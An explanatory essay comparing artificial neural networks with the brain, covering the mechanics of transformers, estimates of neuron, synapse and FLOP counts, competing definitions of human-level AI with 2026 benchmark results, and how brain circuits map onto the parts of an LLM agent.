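# How neural networks differ from brains, and how much better algorithms would have to get to match human-level AI

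## Brains, neural networks and what human-level AI means

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Both the name and the original idea came from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as small logical devices that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Engineers have since developed the networks mostly without imitating the brain. Like brains, the networks behind today's AI have connected units and learn by changing the connections, but they share little else. Brains have many types of cells and specialised regions that signal back and forth, and they learn from far less data. Researchers disagree about whether AI has to overcome any of these differences to match human intellectual ability, and about how much its algorithms would have to improve.

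### How an artificial network works

A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.3, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is positive, so the output is 0.8. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and people often compare them with the brain's synapses. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

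Engineers stack units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose early layers detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces and objects. The model learns these features during training, without anyone programming them by hand.

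Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which measures how wrong the output is, calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved a little, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the right output for the unit above was 1. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Its slope is −0.8 with respect to the first weight and −0.4 with respect to the second weight and the bias. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters become 0.58, −0.26 and 0.14, and the same inputs now give 1.04, which is off by 0.04 instead of 0.2. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass, and a large training run repeats this cycle over trillions of pieces of data.

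A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict text, then train further to answer, reason and act. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design from 2017. It cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with a step called attention, in which the network computes three lists of numbers for every position in the text, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". The network compares the query at one position with the keys at others to get relevance scores, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", this lets the position of "it" take in information from "trophy". A block of ordinary units then processes each position separately.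 After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then refine the model on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. The parameters stay fixed during ordinary use, so whatever a model picks up in a conversation is stored in the text it is processing or in notes that the surrounding software keeps.

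### The brain in rough numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites, and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a longer fibre called an axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and much of learning seems to consist of these changes. Synapses resemble the weights in an artificial neural network and neurons resemble its units, but a spike occurs at a particular moment, whereas an artificial unit outputs a number.

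The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men. Researchers broke up the brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained intact, then collected the nuclei in a known volume of liquid for counting, a method described in *All brains are made of this*. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that four brains are too few to establish the average precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals meet only at their edges, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference. It is safer to say that the brain has somewhere between 60 and 100 billion neurons. This uncertainty matters little for arguments that deal in factors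 of ten or a thousand. The number of synapses is even less certain. At roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, the total is about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

About 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives that figure alongside three studies whose ranges together span 7 to 32 billion, with twofold differences between individuals. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Much smaller structures, such as the thalamus, basal ganglia, hippocampus and brainstem, lie beneath the cortex or are folded in under its edges, and they constantly exchange signals with it. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* estimates that the whole brain runs on 15 to 25 watts.

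### Computing power, data and algorithms

Of the three inputs to AI progress, computing power is the easiest to count. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, so the unit in the worked example needs 4 FLOP to compute its sum, two for the multiplications and two for the additions. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴.

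Data is what the network trains on, such as text, images, recordings and, increasingly, material that other AI systems have generated. Algorithms are the design of the network and the method of training it. An algorithmic improvement gives better results from the same computing power or data. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less computing power than its earlier GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests.

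The computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and the size of datasets about two and a half times a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Researchers often multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute", which on these figures has grown ten- to thirtyfold a year. It still helps to track the two factors separately, because a company can buy more chips and, up to a point, more data, but someone has to discover better algorithms.

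### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The best AI systems write and debug software, operate ordinary computer programs and do original mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to results collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AI systems can also work on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by the length of task they are predicted to complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In May 2026 METR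 added a warning that its tasks, which are mostly in software, no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Ability remains uneven, and a system that does research mathematics can still fail at paid jobs that a competent freelancer would finish in an afternoon.

### Three meanings of human-level AI

Human-level AI, broadly, is AI that can do and learn the range of intellectual work people can, and many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition or a test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang had earlier offered a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such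 agents building Nvidia at zero.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" cannot define anything, since people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and are good only at a narrow range of tasks. This seems right for formal definitions, but a practical comparison only needs to specify a group of people and a set of tasks. The definitions in use differ mainly in which tasks they choose.

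One way to define human-level AI is by test scores. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models already outscore experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader set of tests. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures ten abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total is out of date, since it is a 2025 model, but the unevenness of its scores is still informative. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

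An older objection applies to tests of any sort. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that a high score measures skill, and that a system can gain skill from enough training data without any general ability to reason, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar case against recent announcements of AGI in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI always meant flexibility in new situations, which success on benchmarks does not establish.

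Others ask whether AI can do people's jobs. The Remote Labor Index takes 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The index probably overstates how well AI could do whole jobs, because it leaves out physical work and direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, warn that its tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a profession.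 METR similarly cautions that its own measurements compare AI with a new hire who lacks context, not with someone who has known the project for years.

The most demanding definition of human-level AI concerns learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the term AGI, partly because human ability is not truly general, but it also proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tries to measure this with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

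The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. In one run with its hidden reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

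This does not show that AI now learns as people do. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI. The count of actions also leaves out the enormous amount of data used to train the model before it played its first game. Each game is also short, while a job takes months to learn. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a "robot college student test" of whether a machine could go through university. Musser (2024) wrote in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* that language models fail this test because their knowledge is fixed after training.

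So whether current AI is missing anything depends on what human-level means. If it means doing well on expert examinations, one can reasonably say that little is missing. If it means doing people's jobs, the shortfall is large, though the causes may be as mundane as clumsiness with design software, which more training of the present kind might fix. The case for a missing ingredient is strongest if human-level AI means learning any new job as a person does. That requires continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience without losing earlier skills, and perhaps human sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill from little data.

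### The question as a chain of claims

The case for better algorithms, beyond larger computers and more data, depends on four claims:

1. Brains have features that current neural networks lack.
2. Some of those features are necessary for human-level AI.
3. Scaling, meaning more computing power and data with present methods, will not supply them.
4. Algorithms must therefore improve by some amount, which researchers can try to estimate.

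Few people dispute that brains and neural networks differ. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists several features of brains, including circuits that evolution has encoded in the genome, neurons in the cortex that fire only about once every ten seconds, and an ability to balance many goals at once. It is much harder to show that human-level AI would need such features. The article estimates that a conversation with a model like ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a brain, but a machine can use more power and still do the same intellectual work. Learning from little data is a more plausible requirement, at least for jobs where little data exists.

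People who expect present methods to scale reject the third claim. They think larger networks with more varied training will develop the missing abilities, or good enough substitutes. Others doubt the size of the gap, because it depends on which tasks one compares and on whether the brain's evolution counts as training. Those who think a major discovery is missing accept all four claims, but they have difficulty saying how much better algorithms would have to get. A single factor, such as ten or a million, can describe the improvement if a better algorithm merely reaches the same result with less computing power, but no such factor exists if the algorithm makes possible something the old method could not do at any scale.

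## How much computation a neuron or a synapse does

A biological neuron turns many inputs into one output, as an artificial unit does, but it takes far more steps to do so, and neuroscientists disagree about which of them matter. If one neuron computes as much as a thousand artificial units, the largest models are much further from the size of a brain than a count of synapses suggests, and more of the gap between them and human ability could be due to scale. If most of the extra steps do no useful computing, today's computers may already be fast enough and lack only the right algorithm.

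### What happens inside a neuron

Whether a neuron fires depends partly on when its inputs arrive. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the voltage across the neuron's membrane for some milliseconds, and then the effect fades. The neuron fires when the voltage climbs from a resting level of about −70 millivolts to a threshold near −55, so two spikes may make it fire if they arrive together but not if they arrive 50 milliseconds apart. Some circuits depend on much finer timing. Neurons in the owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* In other circuits, the average firing rate may be all that matters.

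Inputs also interact in the dendrites before they reach the cell body. Many synapses carry NMDA receptors, proteins that let in much more current when the voltage around them is already high. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active, and if enough are active at once, the branch can produce a local spike of its own. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result by Poirazi and Mel, who needed an artificial network of at least two layers to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. One layer represented the dendritic branches and the other the cell body. The review also covers experiments in which dendrites responded strongly to an input just at threshold and weakly to a larger one. Such a dendrite can compute "one or the other but not both", which a single standard artificial unit cannot.

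Neurons also differ from one another far more than artificial units do. A cell may use a few dozen of the 200 to 300 known types of ion channel, the pores that control its voltage. Its synapses may use fast receptors, whose effect fades in a few milliseconds, or NMDA receptors, whose effect lasts tens of milliseconds. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* suggests that this variety helps explain why some neurons respond briefly and others hold a signal for longer.

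Neurons also send slower chemical signals. They release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and change how groups of neurons respond over seconds or minutes. Releasing one packet of these molecules can take several hundred spikes. Carlsmith thinks these signals clearly matter to behaviour but would add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain, because they are slow and infrequent and act on groups of cells.

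### Matching one neuron with a network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) made the best-known attempt to measure a neuron's complexity, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They began with an existing computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex. The simulation solves thousands of equations to track the voltage in every part of the cell. They fed random spikes into its synapses, recorded the cell's response, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. The size of the smallest network that succeeds is a rough measure of the neuron's complexity.

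They first tried the method on the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook simplification that sums its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit matched it. The pyramidal neuron was much harder, and ordinary fully connected networks failed. A temporal convolutional network worked. It slides learned filters along a recording so that each prediction draws on a stretch of past input, and it had seven layers with 128 filters (channels) in each. On inputs not used in training, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it gave the one with the spike a higher spike probability 99.1% of the time. Spikes are rare, so a network with this score could still mistime a fair number of them.

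The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now did just as well, accounting for 95.0% of the variation in voltage and scoring the same 99.1% on predicting spikes. Most of the neuron's apparent depth therefore came from these receptors. Even without them, a single hidden unit could not match the cell, so some complexity remained.

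The study appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021, and readers soon turned it into a rule of thumb. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took it to mean that matching one neuron requires five to eight layers and about 1,000 units, and concluded that people probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre at the authors' university, gives a figure of 600 to 900 units.

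The amount of computation looks even larger in FLOP. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, and it uses each one about once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. That comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons, Carlsmith's round figure.

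### Does the extra complexity do useful work?

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller one might do as well and their training may have failed to find it. *Parallel functional architectures* presents its own four-layer version and notes that the original results were already close to their best at that depth.

The experiment showed that a network of this size can predict the neuron, but it did not test whether the neuron can do what such a network can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

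A neuron may also be less capable than its matching network because less of it can learn. An engineer can train all seven layers of the network. Beniaguev and colleagues explain that learning at the neuron's synapses corresponds to changes in the first layer only, while the deeper layers represent the fixed physics of the cell.

Multiplying the computation needed for one neuron by the number of neurons may overestimate what the whole brain needs, because brains seem to use many noisy cells to represent the same quantity. Carlsmith cites an estimate that about ten variables can describe the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If only the average of a group matters, a program could compute that average without simulating each cell.

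A similar mistake is easy to make with a computer chip. A physicist needs a long list of equations to describe the voltages and currents in a transistor, but in a digital circuit the transistor acts as a switch. Carlsmith applies the usual method for estimating a brain's computation to Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

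The analogy is imperfect because engineers design transistors so that their messy physics doesn't affect the result, while neurons didn't evolve under that constraint. Neurons may use the physical quirks of their dendrites to compute. In a circuit that helps locusts avoid collisions, researchers think a single neuron uses its physics to multiply and take logarithms. This is more computation than a switch does, but a program could do the same calculations directly without simulating the cell.

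Recordings from living animals give the simpler view some support. In 2025, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* used the internal activity of artificial networks trained only to recognise speech to predict spikes in squirrel monkeys. At some recording sites, the predictions captured essentially all of the variation that any model could explain. But each site pooled several neurons, and the finest time window was 20 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond for the simulated neuron. The result therefore concerns what groups of neurons represent, and ordinary artificial units could represent the same things even if each cell's dendrites performed elaborate computations.

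The matching experiment is good evidence that a cortical neuron does more than a weighted sum, but weak evidence that each neuron does as much useful computation for the brain as a thousand artificial units would.

### Estimating the brain's FLOP/s

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any intellectual task a brain can do, given the right software. This may not be the minimum, since a more efficient program might need fewer. His report compares four methods of estimating the number.

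The "mechanistic" method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts, and its core is a short multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumes an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because of energy limits. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Synapses therefore receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second in total. The simplest model needs one FLOP per spike, because a spike is all-or-nothing and the program only has to add the synapse's weight to the voltage when one arrives. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers the way a spike's effect rises and fades, with some room for things the simple model leaves out. He allows a similar amount for learning.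 The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Values from the middle of each range give 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP per spike, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This calculation counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would come to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires, and how much computation this takes depends almost entirely on which model of the neuron it uses. The table uses Carlsmith's figures for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

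| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a compact imitation of many firing patterns | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ion currents but ignores dendrites | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

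Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than enough and uses it as the high end. Dendrites are the main source of doubt, but there is an argument that they should add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10. Without dendrites, one update takes 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and applies its own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more branch points than inputs, which limits how much computation they can add. They add proportionally more if the program has to update the branches every millisecond but processes synapses only when spikes arrive.

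The "functional" method estimates the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, using a job computers can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. A million output fibres, each making ten detections a second at 100 calculations per detection, give 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling up by mass, neurons, synapses or energy gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells take far more computation, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina, which scales to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Moravec left out several things the retina does, such as anticipating motion, which explains some of the difference. But much of it may arise because, as with the pyramidal neuron, predicting exactly what cells do can take much more computation than doing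 their job.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), so a brain that runs on about 20 watts can perform only a limited number of irreversible operations per second. One estimate Carlsmith cites puts the maximum at around 2 × 10²² per second. The fourth method compares how much information the brain and computers move around internally. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, but Carlsmith had not checked this work closely.

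Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are personal judgements about an unsettled science, but they suggest that raw speed was no longer the obstacle by 2020, when the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections, and training a system takes far more computation than running it. Researchers therefore often multiply the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a childhood and compare this "lifetime" figure with the computation used in training runs.

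### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

If one synapse counts as one parameter, a model with a trillion parameters is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a brain. There are reasons to think this comparison overstates the brain's capacity, and others to think it understates it.

A synapse's strength seems to be less precise than a parameter's value. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and other estimates range from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits. A common format for parameters uses 16 bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain with 100 times as many synapses as a model has parameters would store only about 30 times as much information. Synapses are also unreliable. At some, fewer than one spike in ten releases any transmitter, so the brain may need several synapses to do what one parameter does reliably.

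On the other hand, a synapse may hold more than one number. Some theorists model it as a set of linked variables that change at different speeds, which lets new memories form without wiping out old ones. AI agents built with such synapses forgot less. Neurons may also learn by adjusting their ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. The brain also stores information in the pattern of connections between cells, because synapses grow and disappear. Specifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, many more than specifying the strength of a connection, although most neurons connect within a much smaller neighbourhood, so fewer bits are needed.

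The matching network has thousands of parameters for every synapse of the simulated cell. Nearly all of them describe how that type of cell works, not anything the animal has learned, so they should not count in the brain's favour.

Synapse and parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much computation a system does. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token and writes 50 tokens a second performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at two FLOP per parameter per token. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike a second, performs the same number if each spike counts as one FLOP. The brain has 100 times as many connections, but the model uses each parameter 50 times a second. Treating one synapse as one parameter is a reasonable rough guide to storage, but the true ratio could easily be ten times higher or lower, so an argument that needs a more precise ratio is unreliable.

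## How brain regions interact, and how the parts of an AI system do

Two systems with equal numbers of synapses or parameters can behave very differently if their parts exchange signals in different ways. Interaction structure means which parts of a brain or an AI system send signals to which others, when, in what form, and with what effect on learning. Many claims that AI lacks something the brain has are about interaction structure. These claims are hard to judge because neuroscientists know a good deal about where the brain's connections run but much less about what the signals do when they arrive.

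### Wiring, correlation and influence

Researchers use "connectivity" for three different things. Structural connectivity is physical wiring, the axons and synapses that join two regions. Functional connectivity is a statistical relationship in which activity in one region helps predict activity in the other. Effective connectivity is the influence one region has on another. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* stresses that a functional connection implies nothing about its cause.

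Suppose region C sends a signal that reaches region A after 10 milliseconds and region B after 20. Activity in A will then predict activity in B 10 milliseconds later, but silencing A would leave B unchanged. Two regions can also be heavily wired together but have little influence on each other at a given moment, for example because other cells are inhibiting the receiving neurons. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* explains that wiring constrains influence but does not determine it.

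The most direct way to measure one brain region's influence on another is to intervene. In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light, switch them on or off with a laser, and record what changes elsewhere. The effect may still have travelled through a third region that nobody was recording.

### The brain's main circuits

Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, and then through a series of areas that respond to increasingly complex things, from edges to whole objects. Most connections between these areas have counterparts running the other way. In a dim room, for example, a higher area whose activity has come to represent a chair can strengthen the activity in lower areas that fits a chair and weaken the rest.

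In the theory of predictive coding, a higher brain area predicts the activity of a lower one and sends the prediction down to it. The lower area sends back only the difference between the prediction and the actual input, and the higher area revises its prediction until the difference is small. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) cites an experiment in which the primary visual cortex responded less to expected images, as the theory implies. But neurons also respond less to images that appeared recently, so a weaker response doesn't prove that the brain predicted the image.

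The thalamus relays signals from the senses, and it also passes some of the signals it receives from cortical areas on to other cortical areas. Two areas are therefore often connected both directly and through the thalamus. Inhibitory cells around the thalamus can block some of these signals, which lets the brain change which areas influence each other without changing the connections themselves.

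A loop through the basal ganglia helps select actions. At rest, the output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and suppress the parts of the thalamus that promote movement. If the cortex is preparing both a left turn and a right turn, it sends signals for both to the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia. When the signal for the left turn is stronger, one set of striatal cells silences the output cells that suppress the left turn, while another set increases the suppression of the right turn. The thalamus then excites the cortical cells for the left turn, which completes the loop. Similar loops run through parts of the frontal cortex that deal with goals and plans, so the circuit may help select thoughts as well as movements.

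The hippocampus stores episodes quickly. Signals from many cortical areas reach it through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, and it links them by strengthening synapses between cells that were active together. Later, one part of the episode, such as the smell of a café, can reactivate the whole group of cells, and signals back to the cortex revive the sights and sounds that went with it. The hippocampus also replays recent activity during rest, which seems to help the cortex form lasting memories.

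The cerebellum receives copies of the cortex's motor commands through the pons, part of the brainstem, along with information from the senses. It predicts what each movement will do and returns corrections to the cortex through the thalamus. When a prediction is wrong, a separate set of fibres carries an error signal that changes the synapses involved.

Some chemical signals reach a large part of the brain at once. Small groups of cells in the midbrain send branching axons across the striatum and much of the frontal cortex, where they release dopamine. Many of these cells fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when things turn out worse. Dopamine acts on whole groups of cells rather than carrying a separate message to each one. It changes how readily the cells respond and how much their synapses change, so it affects both current behaviour and learning.

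All these circuits run at the same time. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a recorded discussion, Subutai Ahmad of the company Numenta contrasts this with language models, whose layers run one after another. He describes the cortex as roughly 100,000 similar columns of cells, each of which builds its own model of a small part of the world, and says the columns reach a joint interpretation by something like a vote. The voting columns are Numenta's own theory, but the difference in timing does not depend on that theory.

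### How the parts of an AI system exchange signals

The layers of a transformer communicate through a shared list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each token has its own list. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

new list = old list + the layer's result

If the list is (2, 0, 1) and a layer computes (0, 3, −1), adding the two gives the new list (2, 3, 0). The layer has written a 3 in the second place and erased the 1 in the third. Real lists have thousands of numbers. A later layer can read anything an earlier one wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

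Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, and in most LLMs a token can receive information only from earlier ones. In the same Microsoft Research discussion, Nicolò Fusi describes the alternating attention and ordinary units as repeated rounds of refinement that make relevant information more prominent and suppress the rest.

Signals travel through a language model's layers in one direction. While the model processes a token, layer 40 cannot send anything back to layer 10, whereas a higher visual area in the brain can send signals back to a lower one. Information from the model's later layers can reach its earlier ones only through the token it writes, which enters the first layer as new input. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Through attention, each layer can also use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but only at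 the same depth. A model that writes out long reasoning feeds its output back in many times.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers each contain a set of sub-networks called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for the current token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. If the router gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer adds 0.7 times the first expert's output and 0.3 times the second's to the shared list. The experts in a layer do not send signals to each other directly.

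In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) tested whether routing alone produces stable pathways like those between brain regions. At each of three layers in their small model, a router could use a recurrent network (one whose units feed back on themselves over time) of 32 units, a smaller one of 16 units, or a shortcut that did no computing. They trained 20 copies of the model on the same 82 simple cognitive tasks and checked whether different copies used the larger networks for the same tasks. The average correlation between copies was only 0.03. It rose to 0.15 when they added a penalty for using larger networks, and to 0.71 when they also reduced this penalty on tasks the model was still getting wrong.

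The parts of an AI agent communicate through text. The model writes a request, such as a search or a piece of code. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text before writing the next step. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes this alternation of reasoning and action, as well as systems in which several specialised agents exchange messages in ordinary language. An agent can also load notes it saved in an earlier session. People can read all this text, which is useful, but the exchanges are slow.

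The table matches the brain's circuits with the parts of an LLM agent that do the most similar job. The matches are loose and based on function rather than mechanism.

| Brain circuit | Nearest counterpart in an LLM agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback between cortical areas | Written reasoning that the model reads back | Nothing returns to the early layers until the model has finished a token |
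| Gating by the thalamus | Attention and expert routing | The model works out the routing again for every token |
| Selection by the basal ganglia | Choice of the next token or tool | Rewards change the choice during training but not during ordinary use |
| Storage by the hippocampus | The current text and saved notes | The notes do not gradually become part of the parameters |
| Correction by the cerebellum | Little in a text model, though a robot's control software may do it | The control software is usually separate from the language model |
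| Broadcast of dopamine | The reward in reinforcement learning | The reward acts only in training, while dopamine also affects behaviour at the time |

### A blocked road

Suppose a woman is driving to work. Her prefrontal cortex keeps the goal active, cells in her hippocampus and entorhinal cortex track her position on a learned map, her basal ganglia favour the usual turn out of habit, and her cerebellum smooths the steering. Then she sees a barrier across the street. Activity in her visual areas no longer matches what she expected, and dopamine cells fire less because she has not made the expected progress. Signals from the prefrontal cortex suppress the habitual turn, activity in the hippocampus represents other streets she knows in turn, and the loop through the basal ganglia selects one. The next morning she remembers the barrier and turns early, having seen it only once. Researchers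 have inferred these steps from separate experiments, many on rats in mazes, rather than by following the whole sequence in one brain.

Suppose an LLM agent is directing a delivery van. The model requests routes from a mapping program, picks one and sends it to the van's driving software. When the van stops at the barrier, the software adds a line about the closure of Mill Street to the model's text. As the model writes its next step, attention combines information about the destination, the van's position and the closure, and later layers raise the probability of a request for a route that avoids Mill Street. The agent may also save a note about the closure. If the software loads the note the next morning, the van avoids the street. Without the note, the model may well choose Mill Street again, because the experience didn't change its parameters.

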